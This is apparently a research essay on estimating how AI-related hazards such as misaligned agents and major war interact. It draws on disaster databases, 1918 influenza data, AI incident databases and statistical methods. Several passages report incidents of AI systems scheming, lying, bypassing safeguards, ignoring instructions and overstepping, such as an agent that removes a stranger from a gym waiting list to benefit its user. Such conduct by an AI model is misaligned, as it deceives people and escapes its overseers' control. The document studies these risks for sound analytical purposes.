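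GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, recommends that mandatory reporting include near-misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the serious ones, more reliable tracing of which agent did what, and rules about which data developers must preserve. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they completed the repairs and shared the lessons. The data-preservation rules matter most for estimating interactions. If they covered blocked attempts and the total number of runs, investigators could begin to estimate a and b.

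In October 2026, three US federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a control near-miss as an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It also sets up channels for sharing near-miss reports and asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs. Even the basic terms are recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near-misses as incidents, but found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

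Broader reporting would produce many trivial reports. The nuclear program handles this by setting most of them aside early, and Arnold and Llerena argue that it is reasonable to cover a wide range of events as long as each report is short. Getting developers to report candidly may be harder. Hoefer observes that an honest account of what failed, and when the company knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. GovAI proposes testing safe harbours that would give developers some legal protection for early and frank reports. Without such protection, developers may be least willing to describe the near-misses in which only luck prevented serious harm.

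## What do past compound disasters show about the size of interactions?

No AI incident described so far happened during a great-power war, so AI near-misses provide almost no evidence about r11, the chance of catastrophe when misaligned agents and a major conflict coincide. Other hazards have coincided many times, as when epidemics spread through armies or crops failed in countries at war. If such hazards usually did more harm together than the sum of their separate harms, we would have some reason to expect the same of AI hazards. Past disasters would then serve as a reference class, a group of similar cases that forecasters use as a starting point for a new one.

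Disaster records measure harm in deaths or money, not as a chance of catastrophe. The interaction contrast then becomes the average harm when both hazards strike, minus the average harm from each alone. (With neither hazard, the harm is zero.)

### What the disaster databases count

Much of the evidence comes from EM-DAT, a global database of disasters since 1900. It lists an event if at least 10 people died, at least 100 people were affected, or the authorities declared an emergency or asked for international help. In *Reclassifying historical disasters*, Lee, White and colleagues (2024) sorted EM-DAT's 16,535 records of natural disasters into single-hazard and multi-hazard events. They counted a record as multi-hazard if it named a second hazard alongside the main one, such as a landslide after a flood.

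About 19 percent of the records were multi-hazard, and they accounted for 59 percent of the economic losses. But 93 percent of the deaths were in single-hazard records. The average multi-hazard record has about six times the losses of a single-hazard record but only a third of the deaths. Changes in record-keeping explain part of this. No flood before 1988 has a second hazard in its record, and most of the flood deaths in the database happened before then.

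*What can we learn about multi-hazard impacts from global disaster records* (Jäger, de Ruiter and colleagues, 2025) covers only the years 2000 to 2018. Under the rule that Lee and colleagues used, 26 percent of events were multi-hazard, and they accounted for 49 percent of the deaths. These figures rose to 35 and 69 percent when the study also linked separate records of disasters that began within three months of each other and whose affected areas overlapped by at least half. The share of deaths in compound disasters can therefore be 7, 49 or 69 percent, depending on the period and the definition.

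The share of compound events also depends on the database. *Disasters classification in a compound event perspective* reports that they make up more than half of the total for every hazard except wildfires in an American database, but less than half for every hazard except storms in EM-DAT.

Two hazards should do more harm than one even if their effects only add up, so even an agreed share would not reveal an interaction. Jäger and colleagues therefore also compared the average harm from pairs of hazards with the sum of the average harms from each hazard occurring alone. For eight comparisons, they had at least 50 observations of each kind.

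| Pair of hazards | Damage | Deaths | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two floods in succession | too few data | pair higher | pair higher |
| Extreme wind and flood | no clear difference | no clear difference | pair lower |
| Flood and landslide | too few data | pair lower | no clear difference |
| Earthquake and landslide | too few data | too few data | no clear difference |

Two of the eight comparisons found that the pair of disasters did more harm than the sum of their separate harms, two found that it did less, and four were inconclusive. This is the most direct test of the inference in the disaster literature, and it does not support a general rule that disasters are worse together.

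Some of the results have plausible explanations. A first flood can saturate the soil and weaken buildings, so a second flood does more damage. Wind and water often hit the same households, and a household already counted as "affected" by the storm cannot be counted again for the flood. This limit matters less for AI because the chances of catastrophe in the running example are far below 1.

The data are weak, however. For every kind of harm tested, a few enormous disasters pull the average so high that three-quarters of the observations fall below it. A finding of "no clear difference" may therefore mean only that the data are too noisy to show one. Jäger and colleagues also found two successive earthquakes in Iceland with identical damage figures, which suggests someone entered the same losses twice. Two successive floods probably have separate records, which the analysis adds together,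 so double counting could have produced the only clear superadditive results.

### How a stronger hazard can look like an interaction

Hazards that strike in pairs may do more harm than those that strike alone simply because they are stronger. A violent storm is more likely than a mild one to cause a flood, and a big earthquake is more likely than a small one to cause a landslide. The invented figures below show how far this can mislead. Each hazard kills 10 people if it is weak and 100 if it is strong, and when two strike together, the death toll is the sum of the two.

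| | Deaths if weak | Deaths if strong | Share that are strong | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A alone | 10 | 100 | 10% | 19 |
| Hazard B alone | 10 | 100 | 10% | 19 |
| Both, equally strong | 20 | 200 | 50% | 110 |
| Contrast | 0 | 0 | | 72 |

There is no interaction at either strength, but the averages show a contrast of 72 deaths. An analyst who knew the strength of each hazard could compare events of the same strength and correctly find no interaction. EM-DAT does not contain enough information about strength for Jäger and colleagues to do this.

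*Earthquake-and-landslide events are associated with more fatalities than earthquakes alone* (Budimir, Atkinson and Lewis, 2014) found that, at a given magnitude, earthquakes that set off landslides killed almost ten times as many people as other earthquakes. The difference remained large after adjustment for building strength and the number of people exposed to strong shaking. But the study included only 18 earthquakes with landslides, and its model poorly predicted deaths in other such earthquakes.

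Budimir and colleagues also point out that poor communities often live on steep slopes in weak buildings. Such places would have more landslides and more earthquake deaths even if the landslides killed nobody. They could not test whether the joint toll exceeded the sum of the separate tolls, because the data did not separate landslide deaths from earthquake deaths.

Where separate death counts exist, they suggest a smaller effect. Quigley and Borella report in *Humans can make rockfalls from earthquakes more dangerous* that landslides caused more than 20,000 of the estimated 80,000 deaths in the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China, or about a quarter. If landslide deaths alone had raised the toll tenfold, they would have made up nine-tenths of the total.

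Even those 20,000 deaths are not necessarily an interaction. If the same slopes had collapsed on an ordinary day and killed the same people, the contrast would be zero. The earthquake would still have caused the landslides, but that is dependence between the hazards. There would be an interaction if landslides blocked the roads and more people trapped by the earthquake died because rescuers could not reach them. Budimir and colleagues consider this possible.

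*Compounding hazards increase flood economic losses across Europe* (Ronco, Tilloy and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,349 European floods between 1981 and 2020. It counted a flood as compound if a drought, heatwave, cold spell, windstorm or earlier period of high river flow had also occurred in the same region, usually within the previous two to eight weeks. By that definition, 71 percent of the floods were compound, and these caused about 91 percent of the losses.

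Ronco and colleagues note that a larger flood is more likely to meet this definition, because it covers more regions where another hazard could have occurred. To separate the effect of flood size from that of compounding, they grouped the floods by the size of the area affected, and found the link between compound hazards and higher losses strongest for localised floods. They also scored each region on the complexity of its compound hazards. Regions with higher scores had higher average losses per flood. Adjusting for the rarity of the floods' water flows and the region's vulnerability reduced the estimated effect by only about a sixth.

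That result is more convincing than the raw totals, but it doesn't measure an interaction contrast. The score measures the variety of compound events in a region, not how often floods coincide with other hazards. A region where every flood came with a windstorm and no other hazard would score zero. Ronco and colleagues also warn that their method cannot establish causation without further assumptions.

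Disaster records also favor severe events, which can hide a real interaction or create a false one. Suppose a hazard alone kills either nobody or 12 people, with equal probability, and two independent hazards together simply add their tolls. On average, one hazard kills 6 people and a pair kills 12. A database that lists only events with at least 10 deaths would show an average of 12 deaths for single hazards and 16 for pairs. A pair would therefore appear to kill 8 fewer people than the two hazards would separately. The bias can go the other way if officials mention a second hazard only when it did serious damage.

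### Influenza and the First World War

The 1918 influenza pandemic is the best-known wartime epidemic. Wever and van Bergen (2014), in *Death from 1918 pandemic influenza during the First World War*, report that influenza killed around 45,000 American soldiers, almost 30,000 of them in training camps in the United States. The Meuse-Argonne offensive, the deadliest battle in American history, killed about 26,000 Americans.

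Army life helped the disease to spread. At one camp in Virginia, 2.5 percent of a regiment with 78.5 square feet of floor space per man fell ill, compared with 26.7 percent of a regiment with 45 square feet. On the troopship *Tahiti*, influenza killed 77 of the 1,217 people on board. *Mortality Risk Factors for Pandemic Influenza on New Zealand Troop Ship, 1918* (Summers, Wilson and colleagues, 2010) attributes part of the risk of death to crowding and poor ventilation. Fewer young men would have died of influenza if governments had not packed them into camps and ships, so the contrast was probably positive for soldiers.

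The effect is much harder to see in whole countries. The Guardian's *Mortality rates across Europe during the pandemic, 1918-19* (2018) shows how far deaths exceeded the expected number in 14 places. The table below leaves out Finland, which belonged to neither group but had a civil war in 1918.

| | Median increase in deaths | Average increase |
|---|---|---|
| At war: Germany, Italy, France, England and Wales, Scotland, Portugal, Bulgaria | 73% | 90% |
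| Neutral: Spain, Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, Norway, Denmark | 71.5% | 73% |

The medians are almost the same. Italy, at 172 percent, accounts for most of the difference between the averages, and without it the average for the countries at war would be 76 percent.

These figures do not show that the contrast was zero, because there can be an additive difference even when the percentages are the same. If war had already raised a country's ordinary death rate by a fifth, the same percentage increase would mean a fifth more influenza deaths. The war also affected neutral countries. Summers and colleagues write that the pandemic's spread depended on large troop movements, and those troops helped carry it to countries that were not fighting. No country went through this pandemic in a world at peace, so nobody observed the harm from influenza alone.

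Other differences between countries could also obscure the effect of war. *Influenza activity in Saint Joseph, Missouri 1910-1923* cites estimates of excess deaths ranging from 0.2 percent of the population in Denmark to 4.39 percent in India. India sent many soldiers to the war but was not a battlefield, so fighting at home cannot explain why its death rate was more than twenty times Denmark's.

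*Mortality burden of the 1918–1919 influenza pandemic in Europe* estimates that the pandemic caused 2.64 million excess deaths in Europe. The interaction between the war and the pandemic accounts for about 440,000 of those deaths if the war raised the toll by a fifth, and 1.32 million if the war doubled it. Country-level data hardly help to choose between these figures or to rule out zero.

Interactions are hard to measure even with modern records. Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. *The Casualties of War* acknowledges that its estimate of excess deaths cannot neatly separate the two causes. It attributes most of the excess to the war because most of the deaths were at ages with little risk from COVID-19 and, in Armenia, the rise coincided with the fighting. But this attribution doesn't show how many soldiers would have died if hospitals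 had not also been treating COVID-19 patients.

### The Bengal famine of 1943

In October 1942, a cyclone hit the coast of Bengal, then part of British India, and damaged the rice crop. Japan's conquest of Burma earlier that year had cut off rice imports. The colonial government had also removed boats and rice from coastal districts in case Japan invaded. Between two and three million people died in the famine and the epidemics that came with it. The war did not cause the cyclone, so dependence between the two can't be confused with interaction, as it can with earthquakes and landslides.

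The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bengal did not have an exceptional shortage of food during the famine of 1943. Sen calculated that the rice supply that year was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. He concluded that wartime spending had driven up the price of rice until rural labourers could not afford it. Critics reply that the crop statistics were unreliable and that a fungal disease had made the harvest much worse than the statistics showed.

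If Sen is right about the harvest, the cyclone would probably have caused few famine deaths in peacetime. The size of the interaction then depends on what the war would have done after a normal harvest. If prices would have risen almost as far anyway, the war alone explains most of the deaths and the interaction is small. If the damaged crop turned high prices into panic and hoarding, the interaction could be more than two million deaths. Nobody observed Bengal in 1943 with a war and a normal harvest, so historians can only argue about which is more plausible.

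### When the first shock softens the second

In the autumn of 2020, doctors feared that a normal influenza season on top of COVID-19 would overwhelm hospitals. But influenza almost disappeared that winter, largely because the masks, school closures and travel restrictions meant to slow COVID-19 also stopped influenza from spreading. These measures lowered the overlap π but provided little evidence about r11, because hospitals never faced both epidemics at full strength.

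The 1918 pandemic may contain an example of the other kind, in which both shocks arrived but the first reduced the harm from the second. A mild wave of influenza passed through the armies in the spring, before the lethal autumn wave. New recruits were at the highest risk, although one might have expected more deaths among the men worn out by longer service. *Deaths from Bacterial Pneumonia during 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* gives 34,446 influenza and pneumonia deaths for American soldiers, of which 20,837 were among men with less than four months' service.

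*Pathogenic Responses among Young Adults during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* reports that nurses and medical officers in the Australian Army, who were constantly exposed to the virus, fell ill about as often as others in the autumn but died less often. Earlier infections may have given them and the longer-serving soldiers some protection. Selection could also explain the difference, because the army had already lost or discharged many of its least healthy men. If earlier infections did protect them, two waves of influenza together did less harm than the sum of what each would have done to people with no previous exposure.

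### How much carries over to AI?

A contrast in deaths or euros can't be converted directly into a probability of AI catastrophe. A forecaster could instead carry over a ratio, the harm from both hazards together divided by the sum of the harms from each alone. In the running example, r10 and r01 add up to 0.03, so a ratio of 3 would make r11 equal to 0.09. The table shows the total risk T for several ratios if π is 0.05.

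| Joint harm ÷ sum of separate harms | r11 | T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.0033 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.0040 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.0070 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.0175 |

A government that tolerates a 1 percent risk per decade would need to know whether the ratio is above 5. Halving the averages from Lee and colleagues, which assumes that each multi-hazard record contains two typical hazards, gives a ratio of about 3 for economic losses and about 0.16 for deaths. The earthquake study found a factor of almost ten, which would put the risk over the limit, but it compared pairs with earthquakes alone, so the ratio to the sum would be lower. None of these figures is reliable enough to settle the decision.

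There is still a good case for using the reference class, because forecasters estimating r11 will otherwise rely on intuition, and vivid stories about AI and war make a large interaction easy to imagine. Past disasters are the main evidence of how societies cope with two emergencies at once, and many of the mechanisms would apply to AI. A war would occupy the officials who would otherwise respond to misbehaving AI systems, much as landslides hold up rescuers after an earthquake. It might also put governments on alert and make them quicker to shut systems down. Knowing that some compound disasters were worse than the sum of their separate effects, and others less bad, should make forecasters slower to assume that r11 is close to 1 or that the contrast is zero.

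The case against using past disasters as a guide is that they differ most from an AI catastrophe in the ways that matter most. A misaligned agent might deliberately exploit the confusion of a war, which a flood or virus cannot do. Most past disasters also left other regions or countries able to send help, which a civilisation-scale catastrophe might not. Human societies survived every case in the record, so the record contains no example of the outcome that r11 describes, whatever one thinks about observer selection. An average from smaller disasters could be far too low if the danger rises steeply once the response fails completely.

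Forecasters can also get almost any answer by choosing the reference class. Comparing AI and war to successive floods suggests a positive contrast, while comparing them to wind and flood suggests none or a negative one. The closest match would be cases in which one hazard disabled the defences against another, where the contrast probably tends to be positive, as it was in the crowded camps of 1918. That is a reason to give positive contrasts more weight than negative ones, but it does not justify a cap on r11. The spread of past ratios is useful mainly for testing whether a decision would change if the ratio were 3 or 10. In the running example, a ratio of 10 is enough to reverse the decision.

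## What does co-occurrence in AI incident databases show?

AI incident databases record AI failures directly, so using them doesn't require extrapolating from floods and epidemics. Some entries involve two failures at once, such as a chatbot that invents a court case and a lawyer who doesn't check it. But the number of entries two failures share is an unreliable measure of their dependence, because the databases contain only cases in which something went wrong and somebody noticed. This selection can make the failures look much more or much less dependent than they are.

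### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database covers alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system. Near harms include Uber's self-driving cars running red lights (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors decide which ones describe a separate incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. By September 2026, the newest entry on the database's site was number 1,697, although entry numbers are not an exact count of incidents.

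The OECD runs a mostly automatic monitor of AI incidents and hazards. It takes groups of related articles from a news platform, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. Incidents involve actual harm, while hazards could plausibly lead to it. Mengesha and colleagues report that the monitor contains 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

The third large collection is AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Anyone can submit an entry, and reviewers check it before publication. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that AIAAIC had 905 entries in May 2024, when the AI Incident Database had 657. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm. This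 definition excludes failures that stay private.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three collections, removed duplicates and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents collected by the AI Incident Database by type of risk and by cause, including whether a human or an AI system was responsible and whether the act was intentional. In March 2026, the tracker covered 1,366 incidents (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*).

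The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, relies on posts on X instead of news. It looks for screenshots and shared transcripts in which AI systems misbehave. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers or users do not share, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. They scored each candidate out of nine and counted those that scored at least five. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from more than 183,000 transcripts.

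Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject doesn't explain the whole increase. But the number of agents in use probably grew too, and the comparison does not adjust for that.

Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice June's number, and more than 1,600 so far in 2026. Most of the year's posts came from software developers using AI at work. A misbehaving agent in a hospital or an army would be much less likely to appear in the count. The observatory considers its figures an undercount.

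Counting co-occurrence requires at least two failure labels on the same entry. All three large databases categorize harms, but a single failure can cause two harms, so two harm labels don't necessarily indicate two failures. The AI Incident Database hosts a scheme called Goals, Methods, and Failures, which labels technical causes as known or possible. It would be the most useful of these schemes for studying dependence, but in 2024 Paeth and colleagues found that it had been applied to only 188 of more than 750 incidents. Krawczyk and colleagues report that such labels are still optional and that editors fill them in inconsistently.

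### Studies that assign several labels

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) added their own labels to 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Two researchers labeled each incident with up to two harms and every failure mode that applied, and settled disagreements by discussion. Malicious use was the most common failure mode, with 198 incidents. Hallucination, in which a system presents false claims as fact, had 56. Improper use, in which someone relies on AI for professional work without checking it properly, had 23.

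The counts for all the failure modes add up to 557 across 499 incidents. If every incident has at least one failure mode, at most 58 can have more than one. That is a small sample for studying combinations of 14 failure modes.

Hallucination and improper use occur together when lawyers file invented cases in court, and Li and colleagues judge that both failures were necessary for the harm. This does not show that lawyers are more careless when chatbots invent cases, because the two failures would always appear together in these incidents even if they were independent. A careless lawyer whose chatbot cites real cases harms nobody, nor does a careful lawyer who catches an invented one, so neither would normally appear in the database.

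In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. They could assign each incident one harm to an individual, one harm to the wider population and one primary failure mode, and they report how often particular failures and harms appear together. The last column of the table shows the number of such incidents expected if the failure and the harm were unrelated, calculated from their totals.

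| Failure mode | Harm to the child | Incidents with both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating the norms of the setting | Dignity or identity | 147 | 142 |
| Violating the norms of the setting | Psychological | 117 | 122 |
| Over-reliance or misleadingly human design | Psychological | 49 | 45 |

All three counts are close to what chance would give. The first is large mainly because both labels are common. Jiao and colleagues do not test for association, and they treat their findings on failure modes as provisional because the coders agreed only moderately about the failure modes.

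Their coding also assigns only one failure mode to each incident, so it cannot show two occurring together. In one incident, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The coders recorded a reliability failure and noted that nobody had checked the alarm before the police responded, but they did not count this as a second failure. Allmendinger and colleagues likewise assign one type of risk to each incident.

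*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) comes closer to studying combinations. It covers 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components, and two researchers traced where each failure began and how it spread. But it includes only incidents that affected users or triggered an alert to the engineers on duty. This excludes faults that stayed contained, so the collection cannot show how much more often a second component fails once the first has failed.

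None of these studies estimates the dependence between two types of failure.

### The missing denominator

Suppose an AI system has 10,000 deployments, and two independent failures, A and B, each occur in 10 percent of them. The table shows what happens in these deployments and what two hypothetical databases would contain.

| | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All deployments | 100 | 900 | 900 | 8,100 |
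| Database recording 10% of deployments with a failure | 10 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Database recording 5% of single failures and 50% of joint ones | 50 | 45 | 45 | 0 |

In the first database, 10 percent of entries with A also have B. Every entry without A has B, because the database excludes deployments with neither failure. The correlation between A and B is therefore −0.9, and the failures look almost mutually exclusive even though they are independent. Joseph Berkson described the same effect among hospital patients in 1946.

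In the second database, 50 of the 140 entries (36 percent) are joint failures. The true share among deployments with a failure is 100 in 1,900, or about 5 percent. An analyst might conclude from the 36 percent alone that the failures tend to occur together, but would conclude the opposite after calculating the correlation among the entries, which is −0.47.

Joint failures can be over-represented in incident databases even if journalists give them no special attention. If each failure independently had a 5 percent chance of getting an incident recorded, a joint failure would have a 9.75 percent chance, because either failure could get it recorded. Joint failures would then make up about 10 percent of the entries, nearly twice their true share.

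Even a complete record of failures would not be enough to identify an interaction, because the same 100 joint failures and 1,800 single ones could come from very different numbers of deployments.

| Total deployments | Joint failures expected by chance | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100 |

With 2,000 deployments, the failures avoid each other. With 100,000, they coincide ten times as often as chance would have it.

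Mengesha and colleagues show how much a denominator can matter. They studied conversations in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, and estimated how often the chatbot encouraged such harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
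| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The number of entries rose at least sixfold, while the estimated rate of harmful responses fell from 60 to 33 percent. These rates depend on OpenAI's published figures about its own users, which Mengesha and colleagues extended to other companies' chatbots. Their model assigns only 59 percent weight to the conclusion that use rose while harm per conversation fell. But the rise in entries alone would have suggested that the chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

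### Three explanations for one ratio

Most entries require harm as well as a failure, which adds another complication. Suppose p11 is the share of deployments in which A and B are both present, r11 is the chance of harm in those deployments, and s11 is the chance that a database records the harm. The expected number of entries with both failures, n11, is then proportional to p11 × r11 × s11. The same holds for A alone (10), B alone (01) and neither (00). A standard measure of association among the entries therefore splits into three factors:

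**n11 n00 / (n10 n01) = [p11 p00 / (p10 p01)] × [r11 r00 / (r10 r01)] × [s11 s00 / (s10 s01)].**

The first factor measures the dependence between the failures. For small risks, the second is roughly their interaction on the multiplicative scale. The third measures how reporting favours some combinations over others. A ratio of 8 could come entirely from any one of these, or from a factor of 2 in each. More entries would make the estimate of the ratio more precise but would not separate the factors.

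Epidemiologists sometimes study interactions using only people who are ill. This requires good reason to believe that the exposures are independent in the population, which sets the first factor to 1, and that recruitment doesn't favour any combination of exposures, which sets the third to 1. Neither assumption is easy to defend for AI failures. Even if both held, the method would measure interaction only on the multiplicative scale, so calculating the additive contrast would still require the actual risks.

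### Duplicates, shared causes and changing labels

One incident can generate many reports. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,805 reports on 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database, whose editors match reports to incidents by hand. Counting reports instead of incidents would give the most weight to the incidents the press covered most.

The OECD monitor groups articles over a four-day window, so later coverage of the same event can become a separate entry. In the chatbot study, Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and stories that combined several events, which reduced the 77 matching entries for 2025 to three individual cases. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is an example of a combined story, a single entry that covers the observatory's total of more than 300 incidents in July. It mentions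 systems that lied and systems that escaped their users' control. An analyst who labelled the entry with both failures would record them as occurring together, even if no system had done both.

The opposite problem arises when separate entries share a cause. In its round-up of early 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) lists many apparent deepfake scams, with separate entries for those imitating Elton John, Oprah Winfrey and others. If one group of fraudsters made twenty such videos and each had its own entry, impersonation and fraud would appear together twenty times, but these would not be independent observations. Paeth and colleagues propose grouping incidents as variants when they have the same causes and systems and similar harms. Sidhu and colleagues list whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or many as an open problem.

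Adding new labels to a database can also create a false association between them. Suppose a database introduces labels for deception and data loss in 2025 but does not apply them to its 1,000 older incidents. Among 1,000 new incidents, each label applies to 200, and 40 have both, which is the number expected by chance. Across all 2,000 incidents, only 20 would be expected to have both, so the labels appear to occur together twice as often as expected. Comparing incidents within the same year would remove the error. Sidhu and colleagues warn that labels need revision as the technology changes, but that each revision makes it harder to compare incidents over time.

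Media attention probably has the largest effect, because it can influence several of the steps between a failure and its entry in a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six: the harm must be detectable, someone must recognise that AI was involved, a record must survive, someone must report the event, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If a single failure has a 50 percent chance of passing each step, about 1.6 percent of such failures reach the database. If a joint failure has a 70 percent chance at each step, about 12 percent do, so a modest advantage at every step makes joint failures more than seven times as likely to appear.

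### Estimating what no database recorded

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many incidents are missing. Biologists developed it to count animals. They mark and release some fish, then later check what share of a second catch is marked. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) adapts the idea to disease registries, where two incomplete lists of patients replace the two catches.

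Suppose one AI incident database contains 200 incidents of some kind, another contains 300, and 60 appear in both. The first database contains 60 of the second's 300 incidents, or 20 percent. If it also contains 20 percent of all such incidents, the total is 200/0.20 = 1,000. The two databases together contain 440 different incidents, so 560 are missing from both.

This assumes that being in one database makes an incident no more or less likely to be in the other. Without that assumption,

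**missing incidents = θ × (only in first × only in second) / (in both),**

where θ is 1 if the databases are independent and larger if they tend to catch the same incidents. Here the formula gives 560θ.

| θ | Missing incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 280 | 720 |
| 1 | 560 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 2,800 | 3,240 |

An analyst cannot calculate θ from the lists alone, because the calculation requires the number of incidents missing from both. To study dependence between failures, the analyst must therefore first make an assumption about dependence between the databases.

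For AI, θ is probably above 1. Mengesha and colleagues believe the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on largely overlapping sources, so both tend to include incidents that made the news and miss the rest. Suppose there are 1,000 newsworthy incidents and 4,000 obscure ones, and each database independently has a 30 percent chance of including each newsworthy incident and a 1 percent chance of including each obscure one. Each database would contain about 340 incidents, with about 90 in common. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of about 1,280, when the true number is 5,000.

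Differences in scope can push θ the other way, because an incident outside one database's definition can appear only in the other. Missed matches also inflate the estimate. If the analyst recognised only 30 of the 60 shared incidents in the first example, the estimated total would double to 2,000.

A third list helps somewhat because the analyst can then allow each pair of lists to be dependent. The analyst still has to assume that the dependence between any two lists is the same whether or not the third includes the incident. The MIT tracker cannot serve as another list because it uses the AI Incident Database's entries. The Loss of Control Observatory has a different source but covers only some kinds of incident.

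Capture-recapture could also be used on company logs. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to incomplete logs of what AI agents did and sets out six conditions for using it. All its data are synthetic, so its results do not show whether real logs meet those conditions.

The method could at least detect the reporting bias in the earlier example. Suppose two databases each record 50 percent of joint failures and 5 percent of single ones, independently within each kind. Then 50 percent of the joint failures in one database would also appear in the other, but only 5 percent of the single failures would. An analyst could use these shares to correct the counts of both kinds. Deployments in which nothing went wrong would still be missing, because neither database lists them.

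### What records would be enough?

Developers and the companies that use their systems are better placed to count successes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly contain high-level information, while these companies can collect detailed data on their own systems. For two failures, the most useful records would include:

- the number of deployments, with their length and the conditions under which they ran
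- the periods in which neither failure occurred, with enough monitoring to be confident of that
- a separate label for every failure in a deployment, whether or not it caused harm
- the time at which each failure and any harm began

Time order can rule out some explanations. If data loss always begins before an agent starts deceiving its user, the deception cannot have caused the loss. The loss may not have caused the deception either, since a badly designed task could have led to both. Incident databases are often vague about timing. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings, only 1,036 had a date for when the harm began.

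With complete records, an analyst could calculate both the overlap and the interaction contrast. Suppose the 10,000 deployments in the earlier example led to the following numbers of harms.

| | Deployments | Harms | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither failure | 8,100 | 8 | 0.001 |
| Only A | 900 | 18 | 0.02 |
| Only B | 900 | 9 | 0.01 |
| Both | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |

The overlap is 0.01, exactly what would be expected if the two failures were independent. The contrast is 0.10 − 0.02 − 0.01 + 0.001, or about 0.07, so the failures together add much more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Neither result could be calculated from a database containing only the 45 harms. The last figure in the table, 0.10, is based on only ten harms among the joint failures, so its 95 percent range would run from about 0.05 to 0.18. More deployments would narrow it. The contrast would also need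 a causal check, since difficult tasks might produce both the failures and the harm.

### From small failures to a catastrophe

Records like these could provide good estimates of π for small failures, such as how often an agent disobeys an instruction while its monitoring is down. They might also reveal a common cause, such as rushed deployment, that could operate on a larger scale. That would give forecasters some evidence about whether larger hazards will overlap more than chance, but the size of the overlap would not carry over directly. How often agents disobey during a network fault is weak evidence of how often misaligned agents will be operating at scale during a great-power war, and ordinary deployments may contain no example of the conditions that would bring war and misaligned agents together.

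We could not estimate r11 for a catastrophe even from complete incident records. If we counted each of the observatory's 1,600 incidents in 2026 as a compound exposure that ended without catastrophe, the formula for clean exposures would put the 95 percent upper limit on r11 at about 0.2 percent. That is a tenth of the 2 percent that the running example assigns to misaligned agents alone. But in one of those incidents, Eastern Eye reports, an agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list so that its user could join a morning class. Such cases, however many there are, cannot show what would happen if misaligned agents were running critical systems when a major war began.

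## Can experiments measure interactions on a small scale?

Unlike incident databases, experiments can record every run in which nothing went wrong and let researchers control which failures occur together. In a factorial experiment, researchers test every combination of factors switched on or off. With two factors, this gives four groups of runs, called cells. The share of harmful runs in each cell estimates r00, r10, r01 or r11 for a harm mild enough to allow in an experiment. AI researchers have begun to run such experiments, but applying the results to catastrophes requires several further assumptions.

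### What a factorial experiment identifies

Suppose hurried developers tend to drop safety instructions and also to give agents more access. In ordinary use, most runs with both problems would then be hurried, and the hurry might explain any extra harm. If an experimenter randomly assigns runs to the four combinations of the two factors, hurried and careful work will be equally common in each combination, apart from chance. *Sharpening randomization-based causal inference for 2² factorial designs with binary outcomes* (2017) covers experiments with a yes-or-no outcome, such as harm or no harm. Random assignment makes the estimated interaction correct on average, with no assumption about how the factors combine.

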